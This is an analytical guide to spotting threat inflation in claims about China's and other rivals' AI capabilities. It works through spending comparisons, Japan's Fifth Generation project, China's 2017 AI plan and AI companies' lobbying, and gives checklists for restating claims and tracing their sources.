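# How to Detect Threat Inflation in Claims About Rival Nations' AI Capabilities

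## What threat inflation is and why it matters for AI

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Threat deflation is the opposite error. Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" mainly for American foreign policy. Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007) applied it to early estimates of the Soviet threat, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the 2003 war against Iraq. The term has since spread to technology. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among the shortfalls against China that worried Americans, along with gaps in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics and cobalt.

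Underrating a rival may leave a country unprepared, but overrating one may waste money and provoke the hostility the country feared. That is why the Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* calls an exaggerated view of China at least as dangerous as an underestimate. The institute favours military restraint, so it has a side in the argument too.

### What counts as inflation

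Scholars define inflation by comparing a claim with what a disinterested analyst would conclude. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a 2009 collection on the subject, describe it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond the scope and urgency that such an analyst would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a more detailed test. The "marketplace of ideas" is the theory that open debate in a democracy weeds out bad arguments for war, and Kaufmann wanted to know why it had not done so before the invasion of Iraq. Since every threat assessment involves some ambiguity, Kaufmann separates inflation from "ordinary conservatism" by four signs, any one of which is enough:

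- The claim lies outside the range that disinterested experts would call plausible.
- The speaker takes the worst case on question after question, although the questions have little to do with one another.
- The speaker accepts weak evidence for alarming conclusions and demands strong evidence for reassuring ones.
- The argument is circular.

The second sign is useful because errors on unrelated questions should fall in both directions, so a long run of errors that overstate the threat needs explaining. American officials reasoned circularly when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of hidden weapons, and the hidden weapons as evidence of hostile intentions. An analyst would make the same mistake about AI by inferring a secret Chinese breakthrough from Beijing's ambitions, then citing the breakthrough as proof of those ambitions.

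Definitions of threat inflation differ on whether the speaker must intend to mislead. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and calls a sincere appeal to fear "threat emphasis", but concedes that outsiders struggle to tell them apart. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* uses a wider definition that does not require lying. It gives the example of someone who warns skiers on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories from the Canadian Rockies. Nothing in the warning is false, but it omits the probability of an avalanche on that slope. The wider definition suits an assessor better, since an assessor can compare a claim with the evidence but can rarely establish what the speaker privately believed.

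Even so, it helps to separate four things that look much the same in a speech or a headline. The first is deliberate exaggeration. Dean Acheson, Harry Truman's secretary of state, later acknowledged that selling the danger of communism had sometimes required language "clearer than truth", and Donald Rumsfeld, as defence secretary, told staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". Rosenberg quotes both men.

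Institutional bias can inflate a threat even when no one lies. Officials suffer more for putting too few resources into a danger than for putting in too many, and an agency that exists to fight one danger has reason to keep it looking serious. Under that pressure, a department's analysts can all overstate the danger a little at every step.

A defence ministry may sensibly plan for the worst case, using the highest estimate of a rival's capabilities that the evidence allows, provided it labels that estimate as the high end and gives some idea of how likely it is. A minister who then presents the same figure as the best estimate is inflating the threat.

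Honest error occurs when people read poor evidence carefully and still get the answer wrong. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, describes a good example. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. In fact, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The fear was mistaken, but the article says the scientists were "surely right" to act on it, given how little they could know.

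Whether a claim was inflated depends on what the evidence supported when it was made, not on whether it later proved wrong. Before the Iraq war, as Kaufmann records, many independent experts thought it likely that Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. They were probably wrong, but they had grounds for their view, since Iraq had owned such weapons and obstructed inspectors, and the facilities are easy to hide. Senior officials looked at the same evidence and announced that they knew of large stockpiles. Their claim was inflated, and would have been even if soldiers had later found the weapons.

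The same test applies to AI, where evidence goes out of date within weeks. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). The claim "A Chinese model is in the top three" was accurate in July, but anyone who repeated it in September based on Kimi K3 was overstating.

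### Why people inflate threats

Thrall and Cramer sort explanations of threat inflation into four schools: realism, which starts from power and insecurity among states; domestic politics; psychology; and constructivism, which holds that shared ideas and identities shape what a society sees as a threat. When checking a particular claim, it is more useful to ask who could have inflated it and how.

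Political leaders inflate threats to win support for a policy. American government divides power among many bodies that can block change, and a sense of danger is one of the few things that gets them all to act at once. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration got a large education bill through Congress by naming it the National Defense Education Act. Leaders can also inflate a threat by changing the question under debate. Kaufmann argues that the decisive move before the Iraq war was to replace "can we contain this regional power?", which most experts had answered yes, with "will this man attack America?".

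Agencies inflate threats to protect their budgets. The Cato Institute chapter attributes this to how costs and benefits are spread. A defence programme brings large gains to the organisations that run it and costs each taxpayer very little, so the organisations study the threat and make their case, while hardly anyone else finds it worthwhile to check their claims. It follows that official alarm should outlast the danger that caused it, and should be weaker where the response would hurt a powerful group.

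Companies have similar motives. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a long industry campaign that serves the firms behind it. Companies can also have a commercial motive to play down a threat. Exporters do this when the response would close a market to them, and a chipmaker with Chinese customers is in that position.

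Psychological bias can lead people to exaggerate a threat even when they have no motive to, as when they choose the wrong historical analogy or misread a rival's signals. The Cato Institute chapter warns that scholars are too quick to blame misperception, partly because the remedy, better analysis, flatters analysts and puts no one's budget at risk.

Finally, officials control secret information, which gives them more an opportunity than a motive to inflate threats. Only the White House has access to everything the intelligence agencies collect, and it can publish the findings that help its case and keep the rest classified. Scholars dispute how much this explains. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in the journal *Security Studies*, rejects both executive power and public fear after the September 2001 attacks as explanations for the success of threat inflation in the Iraq debate.

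Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders selling a policy | The decision came before the assessment; officials voiced doubts in private that they left out in public | Private and public estimates agree |
| Agencies seeking budgets | Estimates run highest for threats that the agency's own programmes counter, and stay high after the danger recedes | An agency with the opposite interest reaches the same figure |
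| Firms seeking contracts or lighter rules | Warnings grow louder when a bill or contract is pending; investors hear a calmer account | The firm tells every audience the same thing, at some cost to itself |
| Psychological bias | People with nothing to gain err in the same direction | Misses fall on both sides, high and low |
| Control of secret information | Declassified papers contain dissents that the public version omitted | Outsiders with their own data reach similar conclusions |

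Several of these motives can operate at once, and a person can sincerely hold a belief they profit from. A motive also doesn't settle whether a claim is true, since a company that gains from alarm about China may still have described China correctly.

### The technology and the bodies that assess it

The systems in dispute are mostly large AI models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Training and running such models takes many specialised chips, and the processing power available is usually called "compute".

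Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can run and test them without relying on the developer's claims. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data, so careful testers prefer held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public.

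AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate, so two governments can look at the same technology and disagree about who is ahead. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites, says that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and lead its rivals to pursue abilities that nobody has. However, anyone with suitable hardware can now test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas no private citizen could inspect a Soviet missile in 1960.

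Several kinds of organisation do the assessing:

- **Intelligence agencies** can draw on intercepted messages and human sources. The public sees only what the government releases, such as the annual American threat assessment.
- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. By December 2026 its listed acronym was CAISSI.
- **UK AISI**, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models for the British government.
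- **Independent groups** include Artificial Analysis and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which reports on the standing of different countries.

Independent testers mainly test models that companies have released. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points out that China also operates models it has not made public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest.

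### What depends on these claims in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the sharpest dispute was over whether the United States could safely slow the development of more powerful AI, a policy its supporters call pacing. Thiessen (2026) argued in the column *The AI danger that matters most?* that it could not. The column relies on Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence company that sells AI-driven weapons. Brose says that a country behind in missiles could always build more, but that AI helps to build better AI, so a lost lead might never be recovered.

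Three weeks later, *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) replied that people who expect pacing to let China "win the AI race" have misread what Beijing can do. The title, which gave the dispute its historical label, refers to the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s but did not exist. Vagle argues that Americans are again basing their policy on an imagined rival.

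The opposing argument is that China's progress is real and measurable. ABC News reported that recent studies, including Stanford's, found that China appeared to be erasing the United States' years-long lead in 2026. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile". The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at months, down from a year or more. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said that even a constant lag becomes worrying once models pass certain levels of absolute capability, because the follower reaches those levels a little later.

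The analogy therefore suits a thinly supported prediction that China is about to overtake the United States. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that China is close behind, which testers can check on released models. The analogy can also become outdated. In 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mocked warnings of an "AI gap" and pointed to American dominance in chips, research and talent. That was a fair reading then, but it is of very little use in assessing Kimi K3.

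A writer's policy position is a poor guide to how strong the writer thinks China is. NIPP (2026), a paper in a national-security information series, opposes slowing down because China is behind in foundation models and hardware and would gain if everyone else slowed. Hal Brands also sees the US as ahead, but in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) he concludes that a slower pace is possible if Washington is serious about securing Chinese restraint in return.

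People also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about export controls on advanced chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model trained on Nvidia chips that met American export limits. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, found that US officials treated this as proof that the controls were leaking and a reason for more of them, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that the blockade had failed. Some Americans now share the second conclusion. Schiffer (2026) argues in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* that export controls can no longer determine who leads.

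Regulation is the third field. The Trump administration has promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, while Rendall and colleagues fear that racing will weaken safety practices in every country that joins. They add that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. But advocates of safety rules also cite Chinese strength to support their case. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says that China "may be years ahead" in deploying AI and in public trust, and recommends safety measures as the way to compete. This claim needs the same checking as Brose's because it also uses a rival's lead to support a policy.

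Much of the disagreement about a Chinese lead in AI persists because people don't agree on what "lead" means. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities Amodei has in mind, how large the lead would have to be, and how long it would have to last.

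## Turning a claim into something that can be checked

No evidence could refute the sentence "China is winning the AI race" as it stands, because a speaker who loses the argument on one meaning of "winning" can switch to another. An assessor has to rewrite the sentence before doing anything else. A usable version has a quantity that someone can measure, a comparison with a named country, a date, and a result that would prove it wrong. The slogan could stand for any of these:

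- On 31 December 2026, a Chinese model ranks in the top three on Artificial Analysis's index. The claim fails if models from other countries hold all three places.
- During 2026, buyers in China spend more on AI than buyers in the United States. The claim fails if the American total, counted the same way, is equal or higher.
- During 2027, Chinese developers match every new top American model within three months on a held-out benchmark. A single longer lag refutes it.
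- Between 2026 and 2030, AI raises output per worker more in Chinese factories than in American ones. The claim fails if a study using one method for both countries finds an equal or smaller gain in China.

Some of these could be true and others false in the same year. Market announcements often fail to distinguish between them. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, said in the heading of a May announcement that China "is leading", and described the country as among the fastest-growing markets for AI. A market can grow faster than any other and still be much smaller than the largest.

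"China is years behind" needs the same treatment, since it also includes no quantity or test. For either claim, the assessor should choose the data source before looking up the answer. Otherwise they can easily try several measures and keep the one that fits.

### The ladder from plan to effect

Many exaggerated claims start from a true statement about one stage of a technology and end as a statement about a later stage. The stages form a ladder:

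| Rung | Evidence that a rival has reached it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | A published document with goals and dates | The money goes elsewhere |
| Money spent | Accounts or signed contracts | The research fails |
| Laboratory result | A prototype or test score that others can reproduce | The system costs too much or breaks too often to sell |
| Released product | Outsiders can buy or download it and test it | Few people want it, or something cheaper overtakes it |
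| Wide deployment | Surveys of use, or procurement records | Users gain little |
| Military or economic effect | A measured change in output, costs or performance in the field | Other countries adapt |

A single sentence can contain several claims. According to Transformer, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Each of the three needs separate evidence, because even strong evidence of plans and resources is not evidence of progress.

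People who play down a rival misuse the ladder too. Transformer points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That is good evidence about investment, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are weak. A developer can reach the "released product" rung on much less money than its competitors, and anyone can test the product directly.

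### Did China spend three times as much as the United States?

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold to the Pentagon, testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee. People usually remember his claim as "China is spending three times as much as the US on AI", but the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), records three different versions. In his opening statement Wang said China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI". Minutes later he said "the U.S. is still spending three times less than China". When a congressman brought up private investment, Wang agreed that American companies were spending "an incredible sum" and shifted the claim to military AI, where he said China was "investing 3X more".

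Wang compared China with the US government, then with the whole United States, then with the US military. Only the comparison with the government matches the figures behind the claim.

The Chinese figure came from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on an IDC forecast. IDC expected AI spending in China to reach $14.75 billion that year across the whole market, including banks, shops and factories as well as government bodies.

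The American figure came from the law firm Pillsbury's summary of President Biden's budget request for the 2024 fiscal year. The summary gives no total, but its items add up to about $5.3 billion. The largest are $1.8 billion for the Defense Department, more than $1 billion each for health and transportation, more than $750 million for the National Science Foundation, and $730 million for energy research that also included projects outside AI. Dividing $14.75 billion by $5.3 billion gives 2.8, or "roughly three".

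The calculation therefore compares an entire economy's spending with one government's. It also compares a market forecast for one year with a budget request for the next, which Congress had yet to act on. It matters a good deal whether a figure counts money requested or money committed. Time, reporting on a Brookings Institution study, wrote that the Defense Department had committed $557 million to AI contracts in the period to August 2023, less than a third of the amount it was requesting for AI.

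IDC had already published the US figure needed to compare whole economies. Its *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) put US spending at more than half of the world total, or at least $77 billion. On that measure, the United States outspent China by more than five to one.

Comparing the two governments is harder, because Chinese budget documents do not list AI separately. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Acharya and Arnold (2019) took the finance ministry's research totals for 2018 and used descriptions of funded projects to estimate the share that went to AI. The result depended heavily on how they defined AI. Of 594 projects in one set of national programmes, 22 were about AI on a strict definition and 85 on a generous one that included robotics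 and "smart" systems. They estimated that the government spent between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion on civilian AI research, and at most about $2.7 billion more on military AI research.

Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their central finding of "a few billion dollars". They were surer that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year, and thought it probably wasn't dramatically outspending the US government. This contradicted a figure of $70 billion by 2020 that was then circulating among American officials. MIT Technology Review traced that figure to a 2018 speech by an Air Force general, but could not find out where the general got it. Acharya and Arnold's estimate for 2018 doesn't support a threefold gap, though it can't establish what either government spent in 2023.

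Wang's source on military AI was the study *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), which searched contracts published by the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* gives the study's full range as $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, against $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for the Pentagon. The gap is threefold only if you compare the top of the Chinese range with the bottom of the American one.

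Even that comparison doesn't count the same things on both sides. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched for words such as "unmanned", "autonomous" and "robot" as well as "artificial intelligence", so their Chinese total includes drones and similar equipment. Wang left out the additional $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion that the Pentagon spent on unmanned and autonomous systems. With that spending included, the gap disappears, and CSET itself judged Chinese military investment in AI "roughly equivalent" to American. But the true Chinese figure may be higher, because about a quarter of the purchasing records were classified and $1.6 billion is a minimum.

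| What is counted | China | United States | China's spending as a multiple of American spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's figures: whole Chinese market, US federal request | $14.75bn | about $5.3bn | 2.8 |
| Whole market in both countries, 2023 | $14.75bn | over $77bn | less than 0.2 |
| Government research, China 2018 and US 2020 | a few billion dollars | same order of magnitude | probably not far above 1 |
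| Military AI, with autonomous systems on the Chinese side only | $1.6bn–2.7bn | $0.8bn–1.3bn | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Military AI and autonomous systems on both sides | $1.6bn–2.7bn | $2.5bn–4.8bn | 0.3 to 1.1 |

Wang's opening sentence is defensible if read literally, because it named the US government and left the Chinese side vague. But most listeners would assume he was comparing one government with another. His second version, about the United States as a whole, was wrong by a factor of more than fifteen, according to IDC's figures.

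The claim also changed as other people repeated it. Time dropped the word "government" and reported that China was spending three times more than "the U.S.", while Fox News added "government" to the Chinese side of the comparison. Another ratio changed during the hearing itself. Representative Ro Khanna opened by saying that China spent almost ten times as much on AI "as a percent of their military budget". Representative Elissa Slotkin later asked what might happen if China was outspending the United States by three times or more, and "in some cases 10 times". The ratio of budget shares had become a ratio of amounts spent, even though the American military budget is much larger than China's.

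Even if the threefold figure had been right, it would still have been a claim about money. Wang told the same hearing that the United States had the advantage in scientific talent and chips, and had "clearly raced ahead" in large language models.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Forty years earlier, Americans had drawn conclusions about the future of computing from another Asian government's plan. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which aimed to build computers that could reason. The name reflected engineers' count of four earlier generations, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

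It set up a research institute in Tokyo, known as ICOT, and gave it ten years to build what the planners called an "epoch-making computer". The machine would use many processors at once and run on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The planners aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000. They hoped the machines would eventually hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. Over the decade the project spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

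Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck introduced the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They presented the project as a bid to lead the world's computer industry and called for a national centre for "knowledge technology" in the United States. The fear had some basis, since Japanese companies had recently taken much of the memory-chip market from American ones. But ICOT was about a year old and had no parallel computer to show, so in 1983 there was evidence only of a plan with a budget.

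Governments and companies were already responding when the book came out:

- American computer and chip makers founded a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in 1982. Its members paid for it with tens of millions of dollars a year.
- The US Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The goals included a vehicle that drove itself and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.
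- Britain's Alvey programme, which began work in earnest in 1984, had £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest.

The European Community and Sweden started their own programmes. The Strategic Computing Initiative alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that inspired it.

ICOT built five parallel computers that were fast at logical inference. It also wrote software for them, including programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving, and its researchers contributed a good deal to the theory of concurrent logic programming. Hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that they could do the same work more cheaply. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. On the ladder, the project got no further than a laboratory result.

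Some people defend the alarm because it led to funding for useful research. The Strategic Computing Initiative did not produce machine intelligence, but its work on self-driving vehicles, including the Navlab project at Carnegie Mellon University, laid foundations for later driverless cars. It also funded DART, a program for planning military transport that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War. By the defence research agency's own estimate, DART saved enough money within a few years to cover three decades of the agency's spending on AI. In Britain, Alvey restored funding to AI research, which the government had cut back in the 1970s.

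This is a reasonable defence of the spending, and supporters can fairly add that legislators might not have funded the research without a rival to point to. But it doesn't make the forecast about Japan more accurate. The alarm also influenced the research goals, as the Pentagon aimed for machine intelligence within ten years, much as Japan had, and also missed its target. Because a poor forecast can lead to a good investment, an assessor should judge the claim and the policy separately.

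### China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs and have an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to become what Acharya and Arnold translate as "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

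Some Americans took the document as proof that a contest for supremacy had begun. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment with the space race. The comparison was still in use at the 2023 hearing, where Wang called AI "China's Apollo Project". At the same hearing, Representative Nick LaLota cited the 2030 goal and China's "great strides" as his main concern. The Apollo programme had a single goal and a central budget, whereas Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in testimony published by Brookings (2026), describes the 2017 plan as an effort to spread AI across the economy.

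The 2030 deadline is four years away, so nobody can yet say whether China has met the final goal. So far, relying on a single measure would have misled an assessor. IDC's March 2023 forecast ranked China third in AI spending, behind the United States and Western Europe, and expected its market to grow more slowly than any other, which would have made the plan look like a disappointment. Three years later, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, and IDC was counting China among the fastest-growing markets.

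China has therefore got further than Japan did, with products that outsiders can download and test. It is less clear how much of this the plan caused. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which made two of the Chinese models that most alarmed Americans, did not exist when the State Council published the plan. The two countries' plans looked much alike from Washington when they were new. A reader who treated both as forecasts would have been badly wrong about Japan, but dismissing China's plan because Japan's had failed would have meant missing the rise of a serious competitor.

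The final goal also needs restating before anyone scores it. "Primary innovation center" could mean the number of leading models, the number of leading researchers or the size of the industry. The 1 trillion yuan target is easier to check, but officials could meet it by widening the definition of a "core" AI company.

### A checklist for restating a claim

1. Find the speaker's exact words in a transcript or original document, with the date.
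2. Decide which rung of the ladder the evidence reaches, and remove anything in the claim that belongs to a higher one.
3. Write down what each side of a comparison includes: government or whole economy, money requested or money spent, AI alone or AI with drones and robots.
4. Keep totals, shares and growth rates apart.
5. Choose a date and a data source before looking up the answer.
6. State the result that would refute the claim.
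7. Recalculate with at least one other reasonable definition, and report both answers if they differ.
8. Apply the same steps to claims that the rival is weak.

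## Tracing a claim to its sources and to those who gain from it

Even a claim with a quantity, a date and a stated test can rest on a rumour. The assessor next needs to find out who first made it, how that person knew, and what they gain if others believe it. Sometimes this search turns up very little evidence, as with the $70 billion figure for Chinese AI spending.

The tracing has four steps:

1. Follow the claim back to the first person who made it, and note what that person saw, calculated or heard.
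2. Count the independent sources. A second source is independent only if it has its own way of finding out, so that it could have contradicted the first.
3. Write down what each speaker gains from being believed, such as a contract, a lighter rule, a bigger budget or more readers.
4. Look for statements against interest, which are things a speaker admits although they weaken the speaker's own case.

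A claim often has fewer separate sources than it seems to. In June 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that OpenAI had taken down covert operations tied to China. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center pointed out that the story cited only an OpenAI employee and OpenAI's own threat reports, which amount to one source. A reporter would have struggled to find another, since only OpenAI can see who uses its systems. The sensible course is to label the story as OpenAI's account and wait for data from someone else.

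### Sam Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed its national-security side on a podcast the following week, in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to the magazine, Altman began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told the officials that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up.

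When asked for his source, Altman replied, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that he repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. An official who looked into the claim later told the magazine that it "was just being used as a sales pitch."

The claim is weak at every step. Its first known source is Altman, who was repeating what he had heard from people he didn't name. Nobody else confirmed it, and his company would have received the money. China's published 2017 plan set targets for an industry, and the claim that China had a secret crash programme to build AGI would have needed separate evidence.

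The debunking needs tracing too. Transformer, Kanchwala and Landymore (in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*) all took the story from The New Yorker, so they count as one source. Two of them also overstate the quoted verdict, which comes from one official and describes how Altman used the claim. Landymore writes that the official concluded that Altman "had made it all up", and Kanchwala writes that "intelligence agencies" found no evidence of the project. The original reporting is good evidence that Altman made the pitch and offered nothing to support it. It is weaker evidence that he invented the project, because he may have believed a rumour.

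Landymore also reports that in 2017 Greg Brockman, Altman's second-in-command, floated the idea of getting world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against each other for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. People at the company had evidently noticed that rivalry between states could bring in money, though we can't tell from this what Altman believed about China.

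### The letter behind Alexandr Wang's advertisement

Wang's full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025 carried a code that linked to a letter to President Trump on Scale AI's website. The letter made five requests. The first opened with the claim that China's government outspends the American government "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption".

Wang gave no source. Eighteen months earlier, he had told Congress that the ratio was three to one. Both ratios could be true, because "implementation and adoption" is only part of AI spending, but a reader can't check either of the spending figures behind the new one.

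Scale AI's potential gain is easier to see. Wang told Semafor's technology editor that Washington put 90% of its AI money into algorithms and the other 10% into computing power and data combined. He wanted it to adopt the private sector's split, which he gave as 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms. Scale AI's business was data. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company had hundreds of thousands of contractors who labelled and produced material for training AI models. The change Wang wanted would have at least tripled data's share of federal AI spending, and he wanted the total to rise as well.

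Wang also asked the president to make every agency reorganise its data for AI by 2027, and he closed by offering Scale AI as a partner. The company already had a $249 million Defense Department deal from 2022, according to Transformer. That April, Wang appeared before Congress again and urged it to create a "national AI data reserve", The Japan Times reported.

But the letter's second claim about China holds up much better. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before the advertisement ran, and outsiders could download it and compare it with American models. Both claims had the same author and motive, but only the second could be checked this way.

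Wang was more reassuring when he told Albergotti that the US government holds far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, including national security. This claim still suits a data company, even though it makes China look weaker, because a government with a great deal of disorganised data is a good customer. A reassuring remark deserves extra weight only if it goes against the speaker's interests.

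### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. It later published more than 10,000 of them (The White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, 2025), so anyone can read what each company asked for. OpenAI (2025) filed fifteen pages of comments on 13 March. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one supporting each proposal.

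| What OpenAI requested | How China supports the request |
|---|---|
| Protection for participating companies from state rules on frontier-model security, such as California's SB 1047 | Such laws are easier to enforce against American companies, so they help Chinese ones |
| A legal right to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the material anyway; if Americans can't, "the race for AI is effectively over" |
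| Public finance and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Faster purchasing of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces |
| Fewer limits on sales to friendly countries, and bans there on Huawei chips | China will pressure poorer countries to adopt its systems |

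All five requests would have helped OpenAI's business. That is normal in a lobbying document and doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it means each one needs separate support. A real Chinese threat could justify building power lines without having any bearing on copyright. OpenAI predicted that losing access to copyrighted material would end the race, but did not estimate how much worse its models would become.

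A quick way to find the weak points in such a filing is to read one from someone with the opposite interest. Just Security lists the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, among those who answered the same request. The speaker's past statements are also worth checking. When Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's request for protection from state bills, it noted that Altman had called for AI regulation many times over the years.

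In the filing, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but cited no evidence for either description. A few lines earlier, it conceded that R1's reasoning was "at best on par with several US models". A concession like this, which seems to go against the speaker's interest in raising alarm, carries full weight only when no other interest explains it. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek for customers, so it also gains if they think the Chinese model is nothing special.

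### The same warning against different rules

Technology companies were citing China to argue against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. According to Transformer, he warned that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would cause Americans to fall behind Chinese competitors.

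In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race with China. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

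Chinese AI changed enormously between 2018 and 2025 while the recommendation stayed the same, which is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bad faith. Someone who sincerely thinks that rules slow innovation will see any capable rival as a good argument against rules. Readers can test the claim about SB 1047 on its merits by estimating how many months the safety tests would have delayed American developers and how many months ahead those developers were. If the delay is much shorter than their lead, the bill could not have put China ahead by itself.

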